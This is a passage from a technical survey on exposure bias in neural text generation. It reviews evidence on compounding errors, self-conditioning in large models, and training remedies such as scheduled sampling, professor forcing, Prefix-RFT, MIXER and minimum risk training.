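| Sampling from the 100 likeliest tokens | 35% | 0.17 |
| Sampling with flattened probabilities (temperature 1.2) | 25% | 0.16 |
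| Human text | – | 0.03 |

The decoding method does not affect the error on real prefixes, so these differences come from the text that each method produces. Greedy decoding often got stuck in loops, and in one example it wrote the same sentence about a naval blockade over and over.

Arora and colleagues describe the growth of total error as near-quadratic, but the effect they measured is smaller than that suggests. In the theoretical worst case, compounding would make the total error over several hundred tokens several hundred times as large. Under greedy decoding, it made the total 1.61 times as large. If this 61% excess built up in proportion to length, as their plot roughly shows, then going from half the text to the full text multiplied the total error by about 2.5. That is closer to linear growth, which would multiply it by 2, than to quadratic growth, which would multiply it by 4.

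Their measurements also confirmed that perplexity does not capture this error. As the text got longer, perplexity correlated almost perfectly with the average error on real prefixes (0.9997), but only weakly with the average error on the model's own prefixes (0.40).

### Why the two studies disagree

Length accounts for part of the gap. If the excess under plain sampling rises steadily to 39% by token 512, it is only about 5% over the first 60 tokens, or about 9% at the sixtieth token alone. That is still more than the roughly 1% that He and colleagues measured, but the two results no longer look like opposites.

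The studies also measured different quantities. Arora and colleagues used KL divergence, which has no maximum and rises steeply when a model gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under the ideal distribution. The distances in the other study have a maximum, so a few terrible predictions affect them less. BLEU is even less sensitive because it scores only the output text.

The highest figures come from greedy decoding and beam search, which He and colleagues did not test. They used plain sampling and checked that sampling from the 40 most likely tokens gave similar results. Always choosing the most likely token produces text unlike human writing even if the model's probabilities are right, so some of the 61% is due to decoding rather than training.

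Finally, only the study of the 4-layer model measured errors against the exact ideal distribution, which was true by definition. The other study approximated the ideal distribution with a GPT-2 stand-in that had extra training on Wikipedia, which the model under test lacked. Some of the measured error is therefore a difference in style or subject, and this difference may grow as the text drifts away from its Wikipedia prompt.

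The evidence better supports the small effect for short samples in a familiar domain. For long outputs, especially with greedy decoding or beam search, the GPT-2 results are good evidence of a larger effect, but they don't establish its exact size.

### Unfamiliar domains

Averages over text like the training data can also hide harm that is concentrated in other kinds of text. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained German-to-English models on medical text and tested them on medical, software and legal text, the Koran and film subtitles. They compared models given standard training with the same models after minimum risk training, which scores whole translations sampled from the model.

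Two native German speakers looked for hallucinations, meaning translations that are at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. One model turned a line from the Koran about not listening to deniers into what sounds like a medicine leaflet's warning not to drive or use machines.

| Training | BLEU, medical text | BLEU, other domains | Hallucinations, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.3 | 9.7 | 35% |
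| Standard, then minimum risk | 58.4 | 10.2 | 29% |
| Standard with label smoothing | 58.9 | 11.2 | 33% |
| Label smoothing, then minimum risk | 58.8 | 12.0 | 26% |

Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the correct token to the others. On medical text, where the standard models hallucinated only 1% to 2% of the time, the new training made no visible difference, so a researcher who tested only on medical text would have concluded that exposure bias did not matter.

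To see why the domain matters, Wang and Sennrich compared the probabilities that the standard model gave to the correct translation and to an unrelated sentence of the same length. Outside the medical domain, the model gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability only for the first few tokens. After that, the two were about equally probable, so once the model had started on the wrong sentence, it had little tendency to return to the correct one. On medical text, the difference at the start was much larger, and the model rarely started on a wrong sentence.

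Exposure bias also helps explain why a wider beam search can make translations worse. A wide beam is more likely to keep a translation with a bad opening long enough for high-probability later tokens to make its total score competitive. When the beam grew from 1 candidate to 50, hallucinations rose from 27% to 39% with label smoothing, and from 24% to 32% after minimum risk training.

The link to exposure bias is plausible but not fully isolated, because minimum risk training changes the loss as well as the prefixes. A translation must also be somewhat fluent to count as a hallucination, so a bad translation stops counting when it becomes garbled. Wang and Sennrich give an example. About a quarter of the out-of-domain translations were still hallucinations after minimum risk training.

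Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, found more direct signs that a bad prefix can outweigh the source sentence. They estimated how much each prediction depended on the source and how much on the prefix. Even a random prefix one token long sharply reduced the influence of the source at every later position. This result can be reconciled with self-recovery, which is easier in open-ended writing because the model only has to return to sensible text. A translation model that returns to sensible text may still produce a good sentence that doesn't translate the source.

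Unlike random prefixes, the model's own prefixes made it rely on the source more than reference prefixes did. Voita and colleagues suggest that this is because machine translations are simpler. Model-written text is therefore not always a harder prefix than human text.

### Large models that see their own mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested recent large models in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They put a dictionary in the prompt that gave a number for each word. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Almost all the models they tested from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families got the first turn right nearly every time. Without written reasoning, even the best of them had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

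An early mistake makes every later total wrong, so the researchers scored each turn only on whether the model had added the right number to its previous total. This accuracy also fell over time. To find out whether length or past mistakes were responsible, they rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, and tested the model at turn 100. The model was less accurate when more of the earlier answers were wrong, an effect they called self-conditioning.

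Even very large models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, became less accurate as the history filled with mistakes. With an error-free history, they were almost perfect at turn 100, so scale had largely removed the effect of length up to that point.

Self-conditioning resembles exposure bias but may have a different cause. In the classic account of exposure bias, a model does badly after its own mistakes because such prefixes are unfamiliar. In self-conditioning, the model may be following a pattern it learned from its training data. Text that already has many errors tends to have more later on, so a good predictor of text should predict more errors after an error-filled record. Sinha and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why increasing model size does not help. If they are right, a model could get better at imitating its training data and still have this problem.

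Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, edited models' own partial answers instead of a conversation. The models had to write the matching strand for a DNA sequence, replacing A with T, C with G and vice versa. Each letter of the answer depends on only one letter of the input, so an earlier mistake is logically irrelevant to later letters. Corrupting letters in the partial answer still made the next letter less likely to be right, while correcting mistakes made it more likely to be right, but by a smaller amount.

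Unlike in the 2019 experiments, where there was recovery, old mistakes continued to matter. The share of errors in the whole answer had roughly twice the effect of the share in the last ten letters. Length also had a harmful effect of its own, but 95% of that effect occurred within about the first 67 letters.

A single mistake can also persist without causing new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B number its answers in a 400-step record-keeping task. The model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval added 10 to one of the numbers in the history, the model continued counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. Repeating the correct count before every message corrected the numbering within two steps. The scoring rule in the running-total experiment can miss this kind of failure. It would have marked the uncorrected runs as right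 because each number was one more than the last.

Mistakes that look like the model's own can also hurt its performance in ordinary conversations. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers into the earlier turns of a chat, as if the model had given them, and then asked the same question again. On spatial reasoning problems, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by an average of 37%. In smaller models, five wrong answers hurt performance more than one did, even though the researchers had picked them at random.

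The evidence from real agent tasks is rougher. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures on three benchmarks and judged that 20% of those on GAIA (assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) looked like self-conditioning. These percentages are probably upper estimates, because an agent may repeat a failed action only because it can't find a better one.

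### Does step-by-step reasoning remove the effect?

In the running-total task, the Qwen3 models trained to reason were equally accurate at turn 100 with their thinking mode on, whether the earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Prompting other models to reason step by step did not remove the effect of earlier errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained the thinking models to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. The thinking models' earlier reasoning had also been removed from the conversation, and their new reasoning did not refer back to previous answers.

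An incorrect worked solution affects models more than a wrong number does. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven reasoning models a problem with one or two incorrect solutions and told them to check each solution before writing their own. Most of the open-weight models lost around 10 to 20 percentage points on competition mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, a high-school competition, one wrong solution lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65% to 41% and GPT-OSS-20B's from 52% to 18%. Telling the models outright that the solution was wrong did not bring accuracy back to normal.

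The strongest models lost much less. On the same problems, GPT-5 went from 88.8% to 88.1% and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 98.8%. On the 2025 problems, GPT-5 lost about six points and Gemini 3 Pro lost about four. These sets contain only 10 and 13 problems, so small differences don't mean much.

Other models had written many of the wrong solutions, so this tests the effect of bad context in general. But Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-OSS-20B revise its own answers repeatedly, and its accuracy gradually fell, whereas taking a majority vote over independent attempts improved accuracy. Reasoning can therefore eliminate the effect on a simple task and greatly reduce it in the best models, but it does not guarantee that a model is immune.

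### Testing preference-trained models

Preference training does not reliably remove this sensitivity either. Nam and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B on three sets of logic and science questions, with three wrong answers already in the conversation. Its average accuracy was 40.2% before further training, 41.3% after ordinary DPO and 39.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers. The reinforcement learning raised Gemma 2 2B's accuracy from 22% to 29%, but DPO hardly improved it.

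Standard measures of progress could miss such a weakness. Like perplexity, DPO loss on held-out pairs doesn't test how a model continues its own output, because the prefixes come from stored text. A win rate uses newly generated responses, but if the prompts resemble the training prompts, it may reveal as little as BLEU did on medical text. Evaluators should therefore include prompts from domains missing from the preference data and report those results separately. They should also count serious failures directly, since hallucinations fell sharply while BLEU rose by less than one point.

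Measurements should use responses long enough for errors to build up, ideally longer than those used in training. They should also cover more than one decoding method, because the excess error of the same GPT-2 model ranged from 25% to 70% depending on the method. At a minimum, they should include greedy decoding and sampling at the temperature people will use.

If quality does fall in long responses, the cause may be their length rather than the model's own mistakes. In Serval's task, inserting irrelevant text before each step was enough to make the counter fail in all 20 runs. Evaluators can separate the two causes by correcting the mistakes in a long response, keeping its length about the same, and having the model continue both the original and the corrected version. Running this comparison before and after preference training would show whether the training made the model less sensitive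 to its own errors or only made those errors rarer.

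## Why did mixing model-generated text into training give uneven results?

The most direct remedy for exposure bias is to put some of the model's own tokens into its training prefixes. Researchers have tried this since 2015, and scores rose on some tasks and fell on others. The results were uneven largely because the early methods changed the prefixes but kept the old targets, the tokens that training makes more likely after each prefix.

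### Scheduled sampling

Bengio and colleagues called their method scheduled sampling. At each position, a coin flip decides whether the true token or a token from the model itself goes into the prefix. The loss for one response is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, \tilde{y}_{<t})$$

where $\tilde{y}_{<t}$ is the mixed prefix. The target $y_t$ is still the reference token at position $t$, whatever the prefix now contains. No gradient passes through the model's inserted tokens, so the model does not learn to avoid a token because of the trouble it causes later.

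Let $\epsilon$ be the probability of using the true token. It starts near 1, because an untrained model's tokens are almost random, and falls as training goes on. Bengio and colleagues suggested linear, exponential and inverse sigmoid decay. They used the inverse sigmoid for image captioning, where batch number $i$ has

$$\epsilon_i = \frac{k}{k + e^{i/k}}$$

With $k = 1000$, for example, the model receives the true token as input 87% of the time after 5,000 batches, 50% after about 6,900 and 4% after 10,000.

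The captioning models trained on 75,000 images. BLEU-4 is BLEU with sequences of up to four words.

| Tokens in the training prefix | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|
| True tokens only | 28.8 |
| True tokens mixed with the model's tokens | 30.6 |
| True tokens mixed with random words | 29.2 |
| The model's tokens only | 11.2 |

The random words, used as a control, produced 0.4 of the 1.8 points that scheduled sampling gained, and 1.4 of the 2.6 points on CIDEr, another measure of overlap with human captions. Some of the gain therefore seems to come from making the prefix less reliable, regardless of which words are inserted. The rest may come from practice with the model's own mistakes, but the control doesn't prove this because random words damage more of the prefix at the same value of $\epsilon$. A random word from a vocabulary of 8,857 is nearly always wrong, while the model's own word is often correct.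 A fairer control would insert the same number of wrong words as scheduled sampling does.

Flipping a coin once per caption, so that each prefix was either all true or all model-written, worked about as badly as always using the model's tokens. Bengio and colleagues thought this was because consecutive errors amplified one another early in training.

### Targets from another sentence

Ranzato and colleagues pointed out a problem with leaving the target unchanged. Suppose the reference is "I took a long walk", and after "I took a" the model writes "walk" where the reference has "long". The target for the next word is still "walk", so the loss pushes the model toward "I took a walk walk".

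The same thing happens in the translation example. After "She poured the cup", the reference word at the next position is "into". Scheduled sampling would therefore train the model to write "into", which ruins the sentence, whereas the expert in DAgger would have supplied "of".

Ranzato and colleagues got uneven results when they tested mixing, which they called Data as Demonstrator. It raised BLEU from 17.74 to 20.12 in translation and from 27.8 to 28.16 in captioning, but in headline writing it lowered ROUGE-2, which counts shared two-word sequences, from 13.01 to 12.18. They wrote that the effect of misaligned targets on generation was not well understood.

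Another of Bengio and colleagues' experiments helps explain the uneven results because its targets could not become misaligned. The model labeled each short frame of a speech recording with a sound category, and the right label depended on the frame, whatever labels the model had given earlier frames. A model trained with only its own earlier labels as context got 35.8% of frames wrong, compared with 46.0% for teacher forcing and 34.5% for the best scheduled-sampling run.

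The mismatch was also severe in this task. The teacher-forced model got only 15.0% of validation frames wrong when given the true previous labels. Neighboring frames often share a label, so Bengio and colleagues suggested that the model had learned to follow the previous labels and make too little use of the sound.

Training on model-generated tokens can fail even when the input largely determines the correct output. Most sentences have a single correct grammatical analysis, yet when a parser was trained only on its own tokens, many of its outputs were not valid trees. One likely reason is that the parser has to work out from the prefix what it has already done, whereas in speech recognition the current audio frame marks the step. Ordinary scheduled sampling still improved the parser's F1 score from 86.5 to 88.1. With only 40,000 training sentences, the researchers couldn't tell whether the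 gain came from less overfitting or from a smaller mismatch between training and generation.

### Huszár's proof

Misaligned targets might be harmless noise that averages out with enough data. Huszár (2015), in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model*, proved that they are not. His proof uses sequences of two tokens. With $P$ for the true distribution, a fixed $\epsilon$ and unlimited data, scheduled sampling minimizes

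$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(y_1) \,\|\, \pi(y_1)\big) + \epsilon\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P(y_2 \mid z) \,\|\, \pi(y_2 \mid z)\big) + (1-\epsilon)\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P(y_2) \,\|\, \pi(y_2 \mid z)\big)$$

where $z$ is the first token in the prefix. The first two terms are those of teacher forcing, with the second scaled down by $\epsilon$. The third covers the cases where the model wrote $z$. It contains $P(y_2)$ without a condition, because the target still comes from the original pair and has no connection to the new first token.

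The model learns its first token from the data in the usual way, so $\pi(y_1)$ matches $P(y_1)$. The best it can then do for the second token is a blend:

$$\pi(y_2 \mid z) = \epsilon\, P(y_2 \mid z) + (1 - \epsilon)\, P(y_2)$$

Suppose half the data is "New York" and half is "Los Angeles", with each word as one token. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, 400 examples give, on average, the following training cases for the second word.

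| Who wrote the first word | "New", then "York" | "New", then "Angeles" | "Los", then "York" | "Los", then "Angeles" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Model | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 50 | 150 |

After "New", the target is "Angeles" in 50 of 200 cases, so a model that fits its training targets perfectly writes a wrong pair a quarter of the time. If the first word always comes from the model during training, half the pairs are wrong. A model trained with teacher forcing on the same data would write no wrong pairs. Scheduled sampling therefore causes these errors, and more data would not remove them.

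As $\epsilon$ falls toward zero, the model learns only which tokens are common at each position. Huszár compared the result to a network that counts positions and doesn't use the tokens it has already generated. Such a network recovers easily from mistakes because they don't affect its later output.

Given an input $x$, both distributions in the blend are conditioned on it, so the blend does more damage the more outputs the input allows. If a prompt asks for the largest city in California, $P(y_2 \mid x)$ already gives "Angeles" a probability of 1, and blending it in does no harm. Speech labeling is close to this case. The blend does more damage in image captioning because an image allows many captions, and most requests to a chatbot allow even more responses.

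The proof describes what training converges to, but real training may stop well before convergence. Huszár used this to explain how scheduled sampling could still have contributed to the winning entry in a 2015 captioning competition. He speculated that the researchers had stopped training early and that the schedule, early stopping and random restarts had happened to work well together.

### A test in translation

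Korakakis and Vlachos (2021), in *Improving Scheduled Sampling with Elastic Weight Consolidation for Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether models learn to disregard the prefix. They used the same method as Voita and colleagues to estimate how much each prediction depended on the source sentence. As the translation got longer, models trained with scheduled sampling kept relying on the source more than standard models did. Korakakis and Vlachos considered this a benefit in translation, because the source stays fixed while the prefix may contain errors.

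They also tested the models with the reference translation as the prefix. These are the BLEU scores for German to English with a Transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models:

| Training | Model's own prefix | Reference prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 34.08 | 35.96 |
| Scheduled sampling | 34.65 | 29.84 |

Scheduled sampling gained about half a point in normal use, where the model continues its own text, and lost six points when the model was given a correct prefix. A model that ignored its prefix completely would score the same in both cases. This one scored nearly five points worse with a correct prefix than with its own, so the prefix still affected its predictions, and Huszár's explanation cannot fully account for the results.

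Korakakis and Vlachos treated the drop in quality as forgetting, because the models had trained first on reference prefixes and then on mixed ones. They added a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most for reference prefixes, which raised BLEU in normal use to 35.19. Human raters also slightly preferred these translations. Because the training targets stayed the same, the penalty limits the damage but doesn't remove its cause.

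### Scheduled sampling for Transformers

Under teacher forcing, a Transformer processes every position of a training text at once. Scheduled sampling prevents this because the model must generate each inserted token before it can choose the next one. In *Parallel Scheduled Sampling*, Duckworth, Neelakantan and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by predicting all the tokens at once from the reference text, mixing some of those predictions into it, and training on the mixture. On a small dialogue model, their method ran at 35 training steps per second, compared with 0.13 for the original method and 47 for teacher forcing.

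The results below are for a 50% chance of using the model's token. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that an output shares with the reference in the same order.

| Task and decoding | Teacher forcing | Parallel scheduled sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (BLEU) | 14.11 | 14.55 |
| English-to-German translation (BLEU) | 28.74 | 28.57 |
| Summarization, 60 million parameters, greedy (ROUGE-L) | 28.66 | 31.16 |
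| Summarization, 60 million parameters, beam search (ROUGE-L) | 34.42 | 34.76 |
| Summarization, 210 million parameters, greedy (ROUGE-L) | 37.91 | 38.35 |
| Summarization, 210 million parameters, beam search (ROUGE-L) | 39.83 | 39.09 |

The abstract gives a gain of 1.6 BLEU for dialogue, but the best average over repeated runs was only about 0.6 above teacher forcing. When the mixed text contained only the model's tokens, the dialogue score fell to 5.63.

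In summarization, the gains were larger with greedy decoding, where the model cannot revise an early mistake. Duckworth and colleagues suspected that translation did not benefit because its outputs are short. Their summarization results give this little support, since the model that handled texts of up to 1,500 tokens gained less than the one limited to 500. But it also had more parameters, so the comparison can't separate the effect of text length from that of model size.

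The parallel method also only partly imitates free-running generation. With one round of prediction, every inserted token is the model's prediction after a correct prefix, so the mixed text contains isolated errors but none caused by earlier errors. Repeating the prediction and mixing brings the text closer to what the model would generate on its own, but in the dialogue task, up to ten rounds made no consistent difference.

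### Professor forcing

Lamb and colleagues avoided misaligned targets by giving model-written prefixes no target token. Their method, professor forcing, runs the network in both teacher-forcing and free-running mode. A second network, the discriminator, estimates which mode produced the hidden states (the internal values from which the first network computes its predictions). The first network trains on the usual teacher-forcing loss, plus a term that decreases when the discriminator mistakes its free-running states for teacher-forcing states.

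A perfect model has no mismatch for the discriminator to detect, so professor forcing leaves it alone, which scheduled sampling does not.

The gains for text were tiny. On a standard corpus, the network's score improved from 1.50 to 1.48 bits per character when it predicted one character at a time. It did no better than with teacher forcing when it predicted one word at a time. The character-level network took three times as long to train. Like perplexity, bits per character doesn't measure the quality of free-running text.

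Human judgments of other kinds of output were more encouraging. Lamb and colleagues used professor forcing to train a handwriting network on sequences of 50 pen steps, enough for a few letters, then had it generate 1,000 steps. Volunteers preferred its samples to those of a teacher-forced network in 77% of 768 comparisons. For synthesized chanting, they rated professor forcing 2.20 on average and teacher forcing 1.30, on a scale from 1 to 3. In speech synthesis, the two methods did not differ when training sequences were shorter than 100 steps. This fits the evidence that the mismatch matters more in long outputs.

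However, the discriminator's feedback is vague. It can show that the network is in an unusual state after "She poured the cup", but not that "of" would be a good next word. It could also miss a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning if the network's states looked normal.

### Self-generated tokens in large models

The original method is even less practical for large language models, because switching between training and generation for every token leaves many processors idle. Cen, Liu and colleagues (2024) adapted it in *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap in LLMs by Leveraging Self-Generated Tokens* by preparing all the mixed text between rounds of training. Their first method, Batch-Scheduled Sampling (BASH), gives each reference token a 20% chance of being replaced by the model's own token, but keeps the reference token as the target. It adds the loss on the mixed text to the ordinary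 SFT loss.

They kept the share of model tokens low because they knew of Huszár's objection. In the "New York" example, their combined loss uses a true first word 90% of the time, so a model that fitted the loss perfectly would get 5% of the pairs wrong.

Their other method, Reference-Answer-based Correction (RAC), changes the target as well. The model writes a complete response, then receives the question and the reference answer and predicts the next token at every position of that response. Where the prediction differs from the original token, it becomes the new target. In one example, the model had calculated 3 × 160,000 + 2,000 as 484,000. After the digits "48", the corrected target was "2", which gives the right answer of 482,000.

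Each target in RAC continues text that the model wrote. As in DAgger, the learner produces the prefix, but a model with access to the answer replaces the expert, so the quality of the correction is limited by how well that model uses the answer.

| Test | SFT | BASH | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, win rate against GPT-4 (%) | 8.03 | 9.07 | 10.37 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics (%) | 56.76 | 60.22 | 59.41 |
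| MATH, competition mathematics (%) | 13.11 | 14.59 | 13.75 |
| General questions after DPO, win rate against GPT-4 (%) | 14.06 | 13.87 | 15.85 |

BASH did slightly better than RAC in mathematics, so a modest number of invalid targets need not do much harm. Both methods made an extra pass through the mathematics data, which may explain some of their advantage over the SFT model. RAC did better on general questions, where many wordings are acceptable and where Huszár's analysis predicts that valid targets matter most.

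The last row matters most for preference optimization. After the same DPO training, BASH's advantage over SFT had disappeared, while RAC's was still 1.8 points. With greedy decoding, SFT scored 14.22, BASH 14.39 and RAC 15.35. The score ranges for SFT and RAC did not overlap across three sets of sampled answers, but these repeats did not measure variation between training runs.

### Reference beginnings with model-written endings

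Putting the reference text first and letting the model write the rest also avoids misaligned targets, as long as the training signal is a score for the finished response. Prefix-RFT, introduced in *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), does this in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. For each problem, the model writes several responses from scratch and one that continues the beginning of a stronger model's solution. Training makes a response's tokens more likely if the response scores above the group's average and less likely if it scores below.

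Like scheduled sampling, Prefix-RFT mixes reference text with the model's own text and gradually shifts toward the model's text, because the reference prefixes get shorter on average during training. It drops scheduled sampling's requirement that the model reproduce the reference token at each later position, so a response that reaches the right answer in a different way gets the full reward.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 51.8 on six mathematics benchmarks with Prefix-RFT, compared with 45.5 with ordinary reinforcement learning and 48.2 with SFT followed by reinforcement learning. This gain is weak evidence about exposure bias, because ordinary reinforcement learning already trains the model on its own prefixes. Prefix-RFT's advantage comes from showing the model parts of solutions it would rarely find by itself. When Huang and colleagues used the beginnings of solutions only as hints, without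 training on their tokens, performance fell to about the level of ordinary reinforcement learning.

Training on the borrowed tokens also had to be limited, because they often have low probability under the model and their gradients can outweigh the rest. Huang and colleagues trained on only the 20% of borrowed tokens where the model was most uncertain. When they raised this to 80%, the model soon copied the length of the demonstrations instead of getting better at solving problems. Adding a full SFT loss to reinforcement learning lowered the average score to 40.1.

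A longer borrowed beginning makes success more likely but leaves less of the response to the model. Wang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL*, worked out this trade-off for a method that keeps the model's continuation if it is correct and otherwise uses the whole reference. Their ideal source of training text is the model's own distribution restricted to correct responses, written $\nu$. If $Q_t$ is the distribution of the texts produced when the model sees the first $t$ reference tokens, then

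$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_t \,\|\, \nu) = \log \frac{p}{\pi(r)} \;-\; d_t S_t \;+\; (1-d_t)\log(1-d_t)$$

Here $p$ is the model's chance of solving the problem unaided, $\pi(r)$ is the probability it assigns to the reference, and $d_t$ is the chance that it completes the beginning of the reference with a correct solution other than the reference. $S_t$ is the negative log-probability of the rest of the reference. The first term does not depend on $t$ and the last lies between $-0.37$ and 0, so a good choice of $t$ makes $d_t S_t$ large.

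Suppose the whole reference has a negative log-probability of 100, and we multiply the model's success rate by the amount left for the model to generate. With no help, the model succeeds 1% of the time and the product is 1. If we give it a beginning of the reference that leaves 50 and success rises to 40%, the product is 20. If the beginning leaves only 5, success may reach 95%, but the product is 4.75. The highest success rate gives a lower product than the moderate one because almost all of the text comes from the reference.

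Wang and colleagues' method uses the success of earlier continuations to learn how much to reveal. They used it only for problems where every unaided response had failed. Across five mathematics benchmarks, it solved the largest share of problems within 12 attempts (67.3% for Qwen3-4B and 70.0% for Qwen3-8B), though another method had slightly higher average accuracy per attempt.

### Rewriting the reference

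Another approach keeps teacher forcing but changes the reference text. In *Finetuning with Sampling*, Karan, Chen and Du (2026) start from an expert's response and have the model repeatedly propose rewrites. They discard any rewrite that is not equivalent to the expert's response. In mathematics and science, a rewrite is equivalent if it uses the expert's information and reaches the correct answer. Metropolis-Hastings, a standard sampling procedure, then accepts or rejects the remaining rewrites so that the text gradually becomes more typical of the model. Finally, the researchers run ordinary SFT on the results.

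The goal is again the model's own distribution restricted to acceptable responses. If the procedure were run exactly, no step could increase the KL divergence between the distribution of training texts and the starting model. Karan and colleagues instead use an approximation that works on blocks of tokens.

Scheduled sampling also makes training text more like the model's own output, but it does so one token at a time and takes its targets from the original text. With rewritten texts, every target comes from the same text as its prefix. On chemistry problems, SFT on the rewritten texts did better than SFT on the originals and preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. It also outperformed a method that trains the model on its own responses, with a copy of the model that can see the expert's answer as the teacher.

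Some responses with faulty reasoning may pass the check because their final answers are correct. The method also discards failed responses, so the model gets little practice in recovering from serious mistakes.

### Model-written beginnings in preference pairs

When training uses a prefix the model wrote, the target must be valid for that prefix. Preference data meets this condition when a judge ranks complete responses from the model. If the policy writes "New York" and "New Angeles", the judge compares them as written and prefers "New York", without having to match each word to a position in another text. The judge may still make mistakes that training inherits, but they are at least mistakes about text the judge has seen.

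Developers could recreate the problem of scheduled sampling if they tried to make an old preference dataset more on-policy by replacing the beginning of each chosen response with words from the current policy, while keeping the ending and the label. A chosen translation could then read "She poured the cup into a cup". Training with the DPO loss would push up the probability of "into" after "She poured the cup", though nobody had preferred that sentence.

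Developers can use such spliced responses if a judge ranks them again. They can also take the beginning of a chosen response, let the policy finish it twice, and have a judge compare the two versions. Marking the policy's ending as rejected just because it replaced the original would be another guess, since the new ending might be better.

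## What did training on whole-sequence rewards achieve, and what went wrong?

Researchers can let the model write a whole response and train it on a single score for that response, which avoids the misaligned targets that can arise when every token has its own target. Between 2015 and 2021, this approach raised scores in translation, summarization and captioning. But it worked only on models that were already fairly good, and it tended to make their output less varied. Both problems returned when developers applied reinforcement learning to large language models.

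### REINFORCE

The basic algorithm, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. The model samples a response $y$, and the training program scores it and moves the model's parameters in the direction

$$\big(r(x, y) - b\big) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $r(x, y)$ is the reward and $b$ is the baseline, an estimate of the reward the model usually gets. The sum is the direction in which teacher forcing would move the parameters if $y$ were the reference. REINFORCE is therefore teacher forcing on the model's own text, with a weight that is positive for better-than-usual responses and negative for worse ones. The reward can be any number, so BLEU will do even though it has no gradient.

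Suppose a model writes "She poured the tea into a cup" and "She poured the cup into a cup" equally often, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.5. Without a baseline, each update makes the sampled sentence more likely, even the bad one. Subtracting a baseline of $b = 0.7$ from the rewards gives weights of 0.2 and −0.2. The updates for "She poured the" then cancel, while at the fourth word "tea" becomes more likely and "cup" less likely. "Into" also becomes less likely after "She poured the cup", whereas scheduled sampling would make it more likely. Training with one score per sentence can thus locate the faulty word, but only over many samples.

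Subtracting the baseline reduces the noise in the updates without changing their average. Ranzato and colleagues estimated the baseline separately at each step with a linear regression on the network's hidden state.

### MIXER

Ranzato and colleagues never got REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time from a random start. REINFORCE can learn only from responses the model samples, and a ROUGE-2 reward stays at zero until a response shares at least one two-word sequence with the reference. An untrained model on their data had a perplexity of about 10,000, roughly the size of the vocabulary, compared with 50 for a good language model. At those perplexities, the untrained model would write a particular two-word sequence at a particular position about once in 100 million attempts, and a good model about once in 2,500.

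The MIXER algorithm begins with ordinary teacher forcing. It then uses REINFORCE to train the last few tokens of each sequence, typically two or three, and keeps teacher forcing for the rest. Every few epochs, it extends REINFORCE to the same number of earlier tokens, until REINFORCE trains the whole sequence. With three tokens per stage, a 15-word headline would take five stages.

Ranzato and colleagues also tested a method that fed the model a blend of its most likely words at each step but still scored one word at a time. These are the results with greedy decoding:

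| Task | Teacher forcing | Scheduled sampling | Blended words | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization (ROUGE-2) | 13.01 | 12.18 | 12.78 | 16.22 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 17.74 | 20.12 | 17.77 | 20.73 |
| Image captioning (BLEU) | 27.8 | 28.16 | 26.42 | 29.16 |

In translation, scheduled sampling gained 2.4 points compared with MIXER's 3.0, so training on the model's own tokens may explain most of MIXER's gain. The reward seems to have mattered more in summarization, where both methods that used the model's own words without a whole-sequence score did worse than teacher forcing. In two of the three tasks, MIXER with greedy decoding also beat the other methods with beam search.

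The gains were partly specific to the metric. Headlines from a model trained with MIXER on ROUGE-2 scored 5.80 on BLEU, below the 8.16 of teacher forcing. Training on BLEU instead raised the BLEU score to 9.32, but those headlines scored only 15.1 on ROUGE-2. One likely reason is that ROUGE-2 measured how much of the reference appeared in the headline, with no penalty for extra words, while BLEU penalizes words that don't match. Training against a learned reward model risks the same kind of over-optimization.

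### Minimum risk training

REINFORCE in MIXER used one sample per input. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, compared many candidates at once. For each source sentence, they collected a set $S$ of candidate translations and maximized

$$\sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\, r(x, y), \qquad Q(y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y' \in S} \pi(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

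$Q$ is the model's probability distribution over the candidates, flattened with the exponent $\alpha$ and rescaled to add up to one. The "risk" is the average loss under $Q$. The loss here is negative BLEU, so minimizing the risk maximizes the average reward. The candidates were the reference translation and up to 100 samples from the model.

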